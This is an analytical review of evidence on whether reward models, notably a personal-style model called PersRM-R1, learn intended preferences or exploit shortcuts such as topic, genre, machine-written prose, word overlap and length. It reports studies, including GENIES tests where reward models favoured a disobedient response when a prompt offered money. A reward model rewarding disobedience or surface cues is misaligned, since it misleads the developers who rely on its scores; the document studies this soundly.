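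Training on five questions also means training on more text, but Wang notes that when Sapkota and colleagues held the amount of text constant, training on several topics still beat training on one in all 24 comparisons. When a writer covers many subjects, a word tied to one subject is no longer a reliable sign of that writer. This favours the student part of PersRM-R1's training data, where every student wrote on every topic, over the news part.

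Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, went further by making topic a misleading clue to authorship. They divided 12 *Guardian* writers into two groups of six. The first group's training texts might all be about politics and the second group's about society, with the topics swapped in the test. A classifier that recognises style should still identify the right author. One that relies on topic will choose someone from the other group, who wrote about that topic in training. A classifier that fails for reasons unrelated to topic should split its errors fairly evenly between the two groups, since each text has five wrong authors in its own group and six in the other.

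They compared the results with an ordinary test on unseen topics. All figures are percentages:

| What the classifier uses | Unseen topics, correct | Exchanged topics, correct | Error within the group | Error in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences of parts of speech | 71.0 | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 |
| BERT, one model per author | 71.1 | 52.1 | 8.4 | 39.6 |
| Word sequences | 77.7 | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 |
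| Word sequences, parts of speech and style measures | 83.3 | 80.3 | 7.1 | 12.6 |

The first two rows matter most. One method uses parts of speech (grammatical classes such as noun and verb), and the other uses BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. Both score 71% on unseen topics. When the groups exchange topics, the BERT method loses 19 points, and its errors fall in the other group almost five times as often as in the author's own. The test on unseen topics made the two methods look equally good, even though it is stricter about topic than a test on unseen genres.

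BERT is small and old, so these percentages are weak evidence of how a reasoning reward model would perform. But the tie arises because a new topic removes a model's old topic cues without penalising it for having relied on them, which is true regardless of the model's age.

The classifiers in this experiment had already trained on the authors they had to identify. In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022) studied a task closer to a personal reward model's, judging whether two texts have the same author. They used Reddit conversations. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), each of their training examples has three texts: two by the same person from different conversations, and one by someone else from the same conversation as the first. The other person's text is more likely to share the first text's subject, so matching texts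 by subject tends to give the wrong answer.

Wang reports results for a model trained without conversation control. Its AUC, the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair, was 0.79 when the different-author pairs could come from anywhere on the site. It dropped to 0.58 when both texts came from the same conversation, where guessing gives 0.5. Most of the model's apparent skill at recognising authors therefore disappeared when subject matter could no longer distinguish them. Wegmann and colleagues found that training with conversation control produced style representations that depended less on content than those produced with looser control or none.

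In a 2026 experiment, which Wang also reports, Liu and colleagues used parallel translations to hold the content of the texts constant. When content predicted the right label in training, accuracy was 94.9% on test texts where it still did and 55.3% on those where it did not. Guessing would give 50%. A model can therefore score above 90% while having learned almost nothing about the intended distinction.

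These studies are not fully independent. Wang warns that three of the most cited studies of topic, including those by Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues and Sapkota and colleagues, all analyse the same collection, CMCC. Sapkota and colleagues also found the same pattern in a second collection, of *Guardian* articles, where accuracy using content words fell from 64.0% when the training and test texts shared a topic to 21.5% when the training texts came from one other topic.

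### Topic leakage and matching within a pair

A researcher might respond by withholding topics as well as genres. Topic leakage, the overlap in content between topics with different names, is one obstacle. *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification* proposes a way to reduce it and tests it on fan fiction, where the topic of a story is the book, film or series it is based on. The method turns each text into a vector that represents its meaning and averages the vectors of all texts on a topic. It starts with the topic least similar to the rest. It then repeatedly adds the topic $i$ with the lowest leakage score,

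$$l_i = \text{mean}(S_i)\times\max(S_i),$$

where $S_i$ is the set of similarities between topic $i$ and the topics already chosen. The maximum is there to catch a topic that is nearly identical to one chosen topic but unlike all the others. The method stops at a set number, 70 in the main experiment, and discards the remaining topics.

To check whether this worked, the researchers built a model they expected to fail on new topics. They masked the grammatical words in each text, so that "The dogs and cats are running in the garden" kept only "dogs", "cats", "running" and "garden", and measured how similar the remaining words were between two texts. Wang reports that this content-only model had an AUC of 0.96 and a composite score of 0.874 on randomly chosen topics. On the more distinct topics, its AUC fell only to 0.95 and its composite score to 0.852. A model based on character sequences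 scored 0.927 on the random topics and 0.926 on the more distinct ones.

The small drop makes sense because the content-only model compares the two texts in a pair with each other, so it doesn't need to have seen their subject in training. It still works when the test topics are less like the training topics, as long as texts by the same author are more similar in content than texts by different authors, which Wang notes is true of this fan fiction data. A personal reward model that matched responses to the exemplar's subject could pass a test on new topics in the same way.

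Content words reflect an author's personal choices, such as "film" or "movie", as well as the subject, so a high score from content words does not prove that a model relied only on subject matter. In a study of Amazon reviews that Wang cites, models that saw only content words and models that saw everything else performed almost equally well. Hiding content words is also an unreliable way to reduce reliance on topic. It helped some simple classifiers on new topics but lowered the accuracy of several neural ones, apparently because it removed evidence about the author along with the topic.

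### Comparing texts from different genres

"Cross-genre" can mean that a test uses genres new to the model, even if the texts being compared share a genre. It can also mean that the model must compare texts from different genres, such as an email and an essay. Li and colleagues built their test entirely from withheld genres but do not report how often the exemplar and the responses differ in genre. If all three are blog posts, the comparison does not test whether the model can recognise a person across genres.

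Results on the second design are much lower. PAN, a series of shared competitions in text analysis, used this design in 2022, as Stamatatos, Kestemont and colleagues (2022) describe in *Overview of the Authorship Verification Task at PAN 2022*. Each pair of texts combined two of four genres: essays, emails, text messages and business memos. The organisers took the training texts from 56 people and the test texts from another 56, and replaced names, places and addresses with placeholders. In half of the 10,478 test pairs, the same person wrote both texts.

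The highest AUC among seven entries was 0.598. A simple baseline that compared four-character sequences had the best average over five measures, although it left 1,262 pairs undecided and labeled only 17 as "different authors". AUC and pairwise accuracy share a scale on which guessing scores 0.5, so comparing 0.598 with PersRM-R1's 92.3% is more informative than comparing it with the 21-way results. Better language models since 2022 may explain part of the gap. But the PAN pairs also offered fewer cues, because the two texts never shared a genre, names could not reveal the subject, and every non-matching text was real writing by another person.

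PAN added spoken genres in 2023. Wang reports that one system scored 0.888 on pairs of an essay and an email but 0.535 on pairs of an interview and an email. The essay and email pairs overlapped with the training data, so the difference overstates the effect of speech. Another entrant's system had an AUC of 0.80 on written pairs and 0.62 on a test that mixed in speech. Separate results for interviews would show whether PersRM-R1 is also less accurate on speech.

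The largest of these studies contains both designs. Ma, Le and colleagues (2025), in *CROSSNEWS*, collected news articles and tweets by the same journalists. They trained several systems on pairs of articles or pairs of tweets and tested them on 500 other journalists, asking each time whether two texts had the same author. They joined short tweets into samples of at least 500 characters. The accuracies below are percentages, and guessing gives 50%:

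| System | Trained on articles, tested on articles | Trained on articles, tested on tweets | Trained on tweets, tested on tweets | Trained on tweets, tested on articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier using word and character sequences | 69.5 | 49.5 | 69.4 | 51.1 |
| O2D2 | 69.8 | 53.9 | 61.0 | 69.8 |
| LUAR | 73.7 | 61.1 | 72.9 | 68.6 |
| PART | 70.0 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 76.8 |

O2D2, LUAR and PART are neural systems. The classifier in the first row fell to chance accuracy in both directions. Ma, Le and colleagues found that it had relied on features specific to each genre, such as colons and dashes in articles and hashtags in tweets. PersRM-R1's drop of 2.3 points is small compared with most of the other drops, which supports the view that it did not depend on such features.

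PART and O2D2 were trained only on tweets but did better on articles than on tweets. They can hardly have learned more about articles than about tweets, but articles are longer and probably easier to judge. A reward model's high score on an unseen genre may likewise be partly due to how easy that genre is to judge.

When one text was an article and the other a tweet, no trained system in the study exceeded 68%. The best result, 78.5%, came from a language model with 7 billion parameters that was instructed to retrieve stylistically similar text and represented each text as a vector. The same model reached 85.8% on pairs of articles. The gap between same-genre and cross-genre results is wider on a separate set of texts collected by HIATUS, a US research programme, in which each writer contributed in five genres. Wang reports that Fincke and Boschee's system placed a match among its first eight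 results for 57.0% of queries within a genre and 22.5% across genres.

### Judges told to look at style

Ma, Le and colleagues also tested the effect of topic on language models that answered in words, which brings their work closest to PersRM-R1. They gave Llama-3-70B pairs of texts with three prompts. One only described the task, one listed stylistic features to examine and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one gave examples of stylistic markers. They then compared two groups of 75 journalists, one with texts on all topics and one with texts only on global politics.

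On tweets, accuracy fell from 82.8% to 67.3% with the plain prompt, from 84.9% to 65.9% with the list of features, and from 82.0% to 64.6% with the markers. It fell slightly more with the prompts that directed attention to style. On articles the drops were smaller, between 2.6 and 8.2 points, perhaps because a longer text contains more evidence of style. Ma, Le and colleagues conclude that a model with only two texts to compare tends to treat a shared topic as a sign of a shared author.

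Topic may not account for the whole loss, because the two groups contained different journalists and political writers may be harder to tell apart. The loss on short texts is still large enough to justify caution about PersRM-R1, whose prompt also lists style, tone and voice as criteria. Li and colleagues could run the same comparison on their own data, because CMCC contains answers by different students to the same question in the same genre.

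## Shortcuts that work in every genre

If both students in a pair answered the same question, a reward model could not use topic to choose between them. It could still use other shortcuts, some of which work as well in blogs and chats as in emails.

Testing on a new domain exposes some shortcuts. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) gives an example in which a model must find the odd one out among five foods. Suppose every training example has four fruits and one other food. "Pick the food unlike the others" and "pick the food that isn't a fruit" are then both always right. But if the five foods are four vegetables and a dessert, none is a fruit, so a model using the second rule can only guess, and is right 20% of the time. Reward models trained on a single category often did no better than chance on a new one. The new category exposed the shortcut because the shortcut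 depended on the old category. A shortcut like "pick the response that a person wrote" doesn't depend on the genre, so testing on a new genre may not expose it.

### When two rules get similar scores

Suppose two rules rank the same $N$ test pairs without ties and choose different responses in $D$ of them. Where they choose the same response, both are right or both are wrong, so these pairs add nothing to the difference in accuracy. In each of the other $D$ pairs, exactly one rule is right. If the first rule is right in $a$ of them, the second is right in $D-a$, and their accuracies differ by

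$$A_1 - A_2 = \frac{a-(D-a)}{N} = \frac{2a-D}{N}.$$

Since $a$ lies between 0 and $D$, it follows that

$$|A_1 - A_2| \le \frac{D}{N}.$$

The accuracies of two rules can therefore differ by no more than the share of pairs on which the rules disagree.

In a hypothetical test of 439 pairs, the size of Li and colleagues' unseen-genre test, a preference principle ranks 405 pairs correctly (92.3%), and a shortcut chooses differently in only 22. The shortcut's accuracy must therefore be within 5.0 points of the principle's. If the principle is right in 15 of those 22 pairs, the shortcut is right in the other 7 and ranks 397 pairs correctly overall (90.4%). The remaining 417 pairs can't show which rule a model follows, because both rules make the same choices there.

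The bound does not work in reverse, because two rules with the same accuracy may disagree often. If each rule made 34 errors, but never on the same pair, they would disagree on 68 pairs, or 15.5%, and both score 92.3%. Comparing the rules pair by pair would reveal this disagreement, which can't be seen from their total scores.

A change of genre helps to tell two rules apart only if it makes them disagree more often. On naturally occurring pairs outside the test, the same two rules might disagree half the time, and their accuracies could then differ by up to 50 percentage points.

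In 2020, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues called this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data of the training kind but behave differently elsewhere. They retrained models, changing only the random seed, and found that models with nearly equal test scores could differ widely under new conditions. An unseen genre is a stricter test than held-out data of the training kind, except for cues that still work in the new genre.

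Additional assumptions can narrow the possibilities. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that hidden variables generate the text, some spurious and some relevant to the intended preference. They prove that the relevant variables can in theory be recovered from the data if their model of how text is generated is right. An accuracy score cannot establish that it is.

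### How Li and colleagues built the pairs

How often a shortcut and a principle lead to the same choice on the PersRM-R1 pairs depends on where the responses came from. The preferred responses include the author's answers to other questions and lightly edited copies. Li and colleagues made the copies by telling a language model to replace exactly five or six words of a text, preferably adjectives, adverbs or verbs, with close synonyms and to leave nouns, names, punctuation and word order unchanged.

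Some of the rejected responses are texts by other authors. Others are imitations, for which the language model had to follow the exemplar's tone, structure, style and content. For the rest, the model had to continue a sentence at random and was encouraged to be absurd or surreal and to avoid logical consistency.

To check the result, Li and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate the similarity of each response to the exemplar from 0 to 10, using 300 samples of each kind:

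| Response | Role in the pair | Average similarity | Possible giveaway in any genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's text for another question | Preferred | 9.41 | None of this kind |
| Copy with five or six words replaced | Preferred | 9.39 | Nearly identical wording |
| Text by another author | Rejected | 3.86 | None of this kind |
| Machine imitation | Rejected | 5.89 | Machine-written prose |
| Random machine text | Rejected | 2.41 | Machine-written prose, incoherence |

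Li and colleagues take the gaps as confirmation that the data provide a reliable signal about style. The gaps also suggest that many pairs are easy. Even the machine imitations, meant to be the hardest rejected responses, score an average of 3.5 points below the preferred ones. GPT-4o produced these scores without training on the pairs, and it rated each response separately. We can't tell from the averages how often individual scores overlap.

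The 5.55-point gap between texts by the same author and texts by other authors is surprisingly wide. Other language models have done much worse at judging whether two texts share an author, especially when the texts are on the same topic. GPT-4o may have responded partly to subject, format or genre, since the instructions covered structure and word choice as well as style.

Word overlap is the simplest shortcut. Replacing six words in a 300-word essay leaves 98% of the words unchanged. Each replacement breaks at most four of the essay's 297 four-word sequences, so at least 273, or 92%, remain. A different text would share very few. A program that counts shared sequences could therefore identify the copy without measuring style, whether the text is a blog post or a chat log.

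This works only if the copied text is the exemplar. Li and colleagues call the copies variants of "demonstrations", which suggests that it is, but the similarity scores give some reason for doubt. A near-copy of the exemplar should score well above the author's answer to a different question, yet the copies score 0.02 points lower. If the copies come from another of the author's texts, they have no special overlap with the exemplar.

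Machine-written prose is a giveaway in either case. Consider a model that always recognises machine text, always rejects it, and otherwise guesses. If the three kinds of rejected response are equally common, its accuracy is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{5}{6} \approx 83\%.$$

Suppose the model can also spot near-copies of the exemplar, and these make up half of the preferred responses. It then has to guess only when the author's answer to another question is up against another author's text, which happens in one pair in six. Its accuracy rises to

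$$\tfrac{5}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6}\times\tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{11}{12} \approx 92\%.$$

The figures assume equal shares and perfect detection, so they show only that two crude cues together could reach PersRM-R1's score. Separate accuracies for each combination of preferred and rejected response would be far more informative than the total, especially for pairs that compare the author's text for another question with another author's text.

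The imitations follow the exemplar's content, so a model that matches subjects will tend to choose the imitation over the author's answer to a different question. High accuracy on these pairs would therefore be evidence against topic overfitting, but a model that rejects machine prose would also be expected to score highly.

Reward models can respond to the source of a text even when it isn't labelled. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models have a slight but statistically significant tendency to favour text from their own base model or its family, compared with reward models built on other bases. The tendency remained when the researchers separated the models by training data. PersRM-R1 and the generator of its machine texts both belong to the Qwen2.5 family, so any such tendency would at first have favoured the machine-written rejected responses. Preference training could have reversed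 it, because penalising Qwen-like prose helps the model rank every pair with a machine-written rejection correctly.

However, a model can score highly without learning a rule against machine text. RM-R1-7B, which was not trained on these pairs, could have relied on general resemblance to the exemplar, which would favour near-copies and reject surreal continuations. Either way, a model's accuracy may not carry over to the intended use. When developers train a personal writing assistant with a reward model, the assistant writes all the candidate responses, so a preference for human text does little to distinguish between them.

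Li and colleagues' filtering may have made the training pairs even easier. For the supervised stage, they kept only the judgements by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct that agreed with the intended label. This removes mistaken reasoning, but it also tends to remove pairs in which the author's style and the more obvious cues point to different answers, which are the pairs that would teach a model to tell the two apart.

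### Judging without the exemplar

Three outside scalar reward models in Li and colleagues' comparison may have judged the pairs with no information about the writer. The appendix describes the input to such models as a query and a response, and does not mention an exemplar. The three scored 62.8%, 64.3% and 68.8% on the unseen genres, ranking roughly 55 to 80 more pairs correctly than expected from guessing. If they received no exemplar, they did so without knowing whose style to look for.

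The random texts alone could account for that. If they made up a third of the rejected responses, a model that ranked all of those pairs correctly and performed at chance on the rest would score 67%. General reward models should be good at rejecting incoherent text, because they learn from judgements of overall quality.

But the appendix describes the generative models' input similarly, as a query and two responses, and those models did receive exemplars. So "query" may include the exemplar for both kinds of model. If so, the scalar models' scores would show only that models trained to rate general quality make poor use of a writing sample.

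In a partial-input baseline, a deliberate version of this test, researchers hide part of the input, train a model on the rest and measure its accuracy. For PersRM-R1, the baseline would train on the same pairs as the full model, but with the exemplar hidden. The three scalar models had no such training, so even if they saw no exemplar, their scores are only a lower bound on the accuracy possible without one. A model trained to recognise Qwen's prose might do much better.

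If the baseline scored about 50%, cues in the responses alone, such as length or machine style, would probably not explain the full model's accuracy, though a more capable baseline might find a cue that the first one missed. Even a more capable baseline could not rule out topic matching or word overlap, because both require the exemplar. If the baseline scored 80%, most of the test would not require knowledge of the person, but the full model might still use that knowledge where it had it.

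The usual training loss allows a reward model to rely on cues that depend only on the response. The loss uses the difference between two responses' scores, so an amount added to both because of the prompt cancels, while an amount added to one because of the response itself does not. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) split the reward into a part that depends only on the response and a part that depends on the prompt and response together. They argue that only widening the gap between chosen and rejected responses neglects the prompt, which may make models generalise poorly. In a personal reward model, the exemplar is part of the prompt, so if the response-only part dominated, the same response would win no matter whose exemplar the model received.

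*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies a similar weakness in reward models that receive an image, a question and an answer. These models can learn to rank answers from the text alone because the pairwise loss doesn't require the score to depend on the image, just as nothing requires PersRM-R1's score to depend on the exemplar.

Another way to test a trained model is to alter its input. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) does this for reward models that score solutions to math problems. It truncates the question, pairs solutions with the wrong questions, or replaces the numbers in the question with random ones, then measures how much the scores change. The equivalent test for PersRM-R1 would shuffle the exemplars among the test pairs. Accuracy should fall sharply if the model depends on the exemplars, though the fall would not show whether it had used their style,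 subject or exact words.

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tries to tie reward-model training to the prompt. A decoder learns to reconstruct a numerical representation of the prompt from the response, and the reconstruction quality is used to train the reward model. The resulting measure had almost no correlation with response length. This method should weaken shortcuts that rely only on the response, but it seems less suitable for personal style, because a response that makes the exemplar easy to reconstruct is likely to share its subject, and a near-copy would score best.

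### What reward models memorise

The most detailed evidence on response-only cues comes from *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026), which trained ordinary scalar reward models on two collections of human preferences. In the first, PRISM, 1,396 people in 38 countries talked with language models and rated the responses from 1 to 100. A pool of 21 models supplied the responses to the first message, and the model with the winning response wrote all the later ones. The second set of preferences came from about 770 English-speaking users of Community Alignment in India and the United States. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all four responses at each turn, and the user picked the best. PRISM gave about 57,900 pairs and Community Alignment about 137,000.

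Verhoeven and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter reward model on 25 different subsets of each collection. Every user's pairs appeared in 20 subsets and were absent from the other five. This allowed them to calculate counterfactual memorisation, the effect of training on a pair on the model's ability to rank it:

$$\text{CM} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair in training}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[p(y_c \succ y_r)\mid \text{pair not in training}\big].$$

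If models trained on a pair give the recorded choice an average probability of 0.95, and models not trained on it give 0.55, the pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.40. A value near zero can mean that both groups of models rank the pair well or that both rank it badly, so Verhoeven and colleagues also analysed the two averages separately.

They then described each response by 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added what the collections recorded about users and conversations. A small neural network learned to predict the reward models' results from the differences between the two responses and from this background information. On PRISM it explained 56% of the variation for pairs in training and 52% for unseen pairs. The table gives the average size of each group's contribution to the predictions:

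| Group of features | PRISM, in training | PRISM, unseen | Community, in training | Community, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the responses | 0.47 | 0.44 | – | – |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as compliance and refusal | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| User's background | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.50 |

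In PRISM, the identity of the model that wrote a response mattered most. The reward models never received the model's name, so they must have inferred its identity from the text. They consistently favoured some language models over others, and this cue worked because their ranking was close to the users' own. When a user preferred a response from a generally unpopular model, the reward models often failed to predict that preference unless they had trained on that pair.

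This experiment held out whole users, which leaves the cue in the test data. Holding out a genre would leave it there too if the same 21 models wrote the new responses. Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding out response models or groups of users. For PersRM-R1, this could mean using a language model other than Qwen to write the rejected test responses.

Community Alignment has only one response model, and its artefact concerned the users. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with no more than secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English proficiency or choice of topics. Unlike the other users, though, almost all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, designed to include more people with less education. The reward models seem to have memorised something about this group from its prompts and choices. Since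 recruitment wave and education almost coincide, the data cannot fully separate an artefact of recruitment from a real difference in taste.

The reward models tended to favour longer and more complex responses, and this simple heuristic carried over to new material. Length and complexity contributed at least twice as much on unseen pairs as on training pairs. The models had memorised the training pairs in which people chose the shorter or simpler response, but on unseen pairs they had no such exceptions and fell back on the heuristic. Similarly, they readily generalised to pairs in which the user preferred a compliant answer but had to memorise those in which the user preferred a refusal. In a separate search for features in PRISM, which did not start from a fixed list, the pairs with high memorisation often had very brief preferred responses, some only one word long.

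The models also memorised pairs in which the user had a strong preference, although an ideal model would memorise only pairs in which the preference was slight. The training loss may explain part of this. For PRISM, Verhoeven and colleagues used a loss that accounted for preference strength. They did not use one for Community Alignment, where the effect was also strong, so the loss cannot be the whole explanation.

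These results apply most directly to small scalar models trained for too long. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data to make memorisation visible, although one pass gave better accuracy (65% rather than 63% on PRISM, and 72% rather than 69% on Community Alignment). A reduced version of the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter model led to the same conclusions. The analysis finds associations and does not show what the models compute internally. The results are also considerably noisy, with only five held-out runs per pair. PersRM-R1 is larger and reasons before scoring, so it may rely on different cues.

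### Training against surface cues

If reward models fall back on surface cues, weakening those cues in training should help most where they mislead. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, tested this with an automatic method. For each training pair, they made versions of the preferred response with plainer formatting, less repetition or more neutral wording, and left the main content alone. During training, the reward model scores these versions too. Let $m$ be the original gap between the preferred and rejected responses, $m_k$ the gap after edit $k$, $K$ the number of edits, and $F$ the number of edited versions that lose to the rejected response. The pair's sensitivity $s$ and its weight $w$ in training are

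$$s = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|m-m_k| + \mu\frac{F}{K}, \qquad w = \max(0.1,\ 1-s),$$

where $\mu$ sets the penalty for a reversed ranking. If the original gap is 0.8 and two edits change it to 0.7 and 0.4, the average change is 0.25, nothing has reversed, and the pair keeps 75% of its weight. A pair whose ranking depends heavily on presentation therefore has less influence on the model.

Liu and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts. In its easy comparisons, the better response also has the more elaborate presentation. In the normal ones the presentation is equal, and in the hard ones the worse response is the more elaborate. Accuracies are percentages:

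| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, usual training | 91.3 | 74.4 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 91.1 | 78.2 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, usual training | 90.3 | 76.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 90.4 | 78.0 | 54.4 |

With the usual training, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 91.3% to 41.3%, below chance, when presentation went from helpful to misleading. Its accuracy by subject still looked steady, at 65.5% on chat, 67.3% on mathematics and 62.6% on code. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three scalar models that Li and colleagues tested, fell similarly, from 89.0% on easy comparisons to 46.6% on hard ones.

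DynaCF raised the smaller model's accuracy on hard comparisons by 8.7 points and hardly changed it on easy ones, as one would expect if the training had weakened a shortcut. Accuracy on the hard comparisons was still only 50.0%, no better than guessing. When Liu and colleagues calculated the sensitivity scores only once, before training, it dropped to 38.5%, because the model had not yet developed the shortcuts the scores were meant to detect.

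Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the edits can remove useful information. This would be a serious problem for personal style, because DynaCF treats headings, bullet points, length and confident wording as superficial. If a person habitually writes in short bulleted lists, length and bullet points are part of why they prefer one response over another, and a personal reward model should be sensitive to them.

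## Training on one kind of preference data and testing on another

Another research group's dataset is usually a harder test than a new genre, because a cue that predicted the label in training may become useless or misleading.

### From Reddit posts to news articles

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an early test of this kind, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained reward models on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts, then tested them on summaries of news articles. The larger model, with 6.7 billion parameters, agreed with human labellers on 66.5% of the news pairs, almost as often as two labellers agreed with each other (66.9%).

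Agreement between labellers is not the highest score a model could reach. Suppose that most people would prefer one of the two summaries in each pair, and that each labeller independently picks it with probability $q$. Two labellers agree if both pick it or neither does, so

$$q^2+(1-q)^2 = 0.669, \qquad q \approx 0.79.$$

On these assumptions, a model that always picked the more popular summary would agree with a labeller 79% of the time. The Reddit-trained model agreed with labellers about as often as another labeller would have, so it still had room to improve.

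The reward model had clearly learned something about content. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a Reddit summary, the model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. But it was also biased towards longer summaries. When labellers improved a summary and made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, while the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. People's ratings of news summaries also tended to rise with length, so this bias probably carried over from Reddit to news and may even have raised the model's accuracy there.

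### From programming to history

In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 combinations of training and test data, including some in which the two were very different. A reward model they trained on Python programming problems chose the better answer to 84% of US history questions. Topic overfitting probably doesn't explain this result, because programming vocabulary doesn't indicate which history answer is right.

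Clymer and colleagues nevertheless call such results misleading. They also wrote tests in which a model that follows the instruction would choose differently from one that follows a plausible but wrong rule. Some prompts asked for an incorrect answer, and others offered $100 for disobeying. Reward models that transferred well between ordinary subjects often chose the accurate answer when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one, and the disobedient response when the prompt offered money.

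The reward model may be choosing the response with the lower perplexity, meaning the one that the underlying language model predicts better. This rule requires no preference training. Across the test data, the trained reward model made the same choice as the rule 70% of the time and the correct choice only 66% of the time. If the model had learned the rule from its training pairs, it should have followed the rule most closely after training on data where the rule works best, but the correlation was weak, at 0.2. Clymer and colleagues suggest that training may instead draw out features that are common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable persona, but they describe their evidence as weak.

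In most of the cases they tried, drawing 6 of the 650 training examples from the test data completely changed how the model generalised, so the original examples must have been compatible with more than one rule. A length rule was harder to change. A model trained mostly on pairs in which the shorter response won still favoured short responses even when the longer response won in 10% of its training pairs.

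### Weak teachers and strong students

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, studied transfer between six established preference datasets, three on helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three on harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). They trained each model on one dataset and tested it on the test sets of all three in that category.

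The models learned by weak-to-strong training, which imitates a problem that AI developers may face: people may have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. A small model stands in for the people. The researchers split a training set in two, and the small model, the teacher, learns from the dataset's own labels on one half. It then replaces the labels on the other half with its own probabilities, and a larger model, the student, learns only from those. If the teacher gives a response a probability of 0.8 of being the better one, and the student gives it $p$, the student's loss is

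$$-0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p),$$

which is lowest at $p=0.8$. A student that fitted every label perfectly would therefore copy the teacher's mistakes. In practice students often do better than their teachers, perhaps because the mistakes follow less of a pattern than the correct labels do. For comparison, Le and colleagues trained another model of the student's size directly on the dataset's own labels, which they call gold labels.

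Their measure of transfer is the student's lead over its teacher on a new dataset $T$, minus any ground that the student lost on the source dataset $S$. With $A_m$ for the student's accuracy and $A_w$ for the teacher's, the net transfer score is

$$\text{NTS} = \big(A_m(T)-A_w(T)\big) - \max\big(0,\ A_w(S)-A_m(S)\big).$$

Among the Llama models trained on HelpSteer3, the teacher scored 74.03% on HelpSteer3 and the student 75.74%, a gain of 1.71 points. On Anthropic Helpful, the student's gain was 1.46 points, from 52.96% to 54.42%. Its net score is also 1.46 because it lost nothing on HelpSteer3. Another student, trained with an added incentive for confident predictions, scored 71.91% on HelpSteer3, 2.12 points below the teacher, and 61.02% on Anthropic Helpful, 8.06 points above it, for a net score of 8.06 − 2.12 = 5.94.

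A model can get a positive score and still perform poorly. The plain student improved on its teacher in both cases, but its 54.42% accuracy on Anthropic Helpful is close to guessing.

Le and colleagues conclude that success on the source dataset can hide failure on others. Their figures support this for absolute accuracy, but less clearly for the students' gains over their teachers. The plain students outperformed their teachers in 22 of 24 transfers, and their average lead was 2.4 points on new datasets, compared with 1.2 on the datasets they were trained on. However, a student's gain on its source dataset was a poor guide to its gain on any particular new one. The Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless led its teacher by 3.09 points on that dataset but had no lead on RAIL. The Qwen student trained on UltraFeedback was 0.41 points behind its teacher on that dataset but 3.61 points ahead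 on HelpSteer3.

### The gap that remains with gold labels

The teacher's mistakes might seem the obvious reason for the low accuracy on new datasets, but the models trained on gold labels had much the same trouble. These are the accuracies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama models with gold labels on the helpfulness tests, in percent:

| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
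|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |

The plain student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 54.4% on Anthropic Helpful, 18.2 points below the model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels. Replacing the teacher's labels with HelpSteer3's gold labels would recover 6.6 of those points. The other 11.7 come from training on HelpSteer3 instead of Anthropic Helpful. Averaged over all 24 transfers, the plain students' gap was 6.37 points, of which 5.22 (82%) remained with gold labels.

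The average combines two very different pictures. By Le and colleagues' accuracy figures, the gap that remains with gold labels averages 8.4 points for helpfulness and only 2.0 for harmlessness. The Llama results on the harmlessness tests show why:

| Training data | Tested on Anthropic Harmless | Tested on PKU-SafeRLHF | Tested on RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 | 92.6 | 90.2 |
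| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 | 89.3 | 81.2 |
| RAIL | 70.2 | 96.5 | 91.1 |

Both models trained on other datasets did better on PKU-SafeRLHF than the model trained on it, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. The model trained on Anthropic Harmless was also 20 points more accurate on PKU-SafeRLHF than on its own dataset. As with the news articles in CROSSNEWS, the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs are probably just easier to judge. Comparing scores along a row mixes the effect of training with the difficulty of the tests, which comparing down a column avoids by holding the test fixed.

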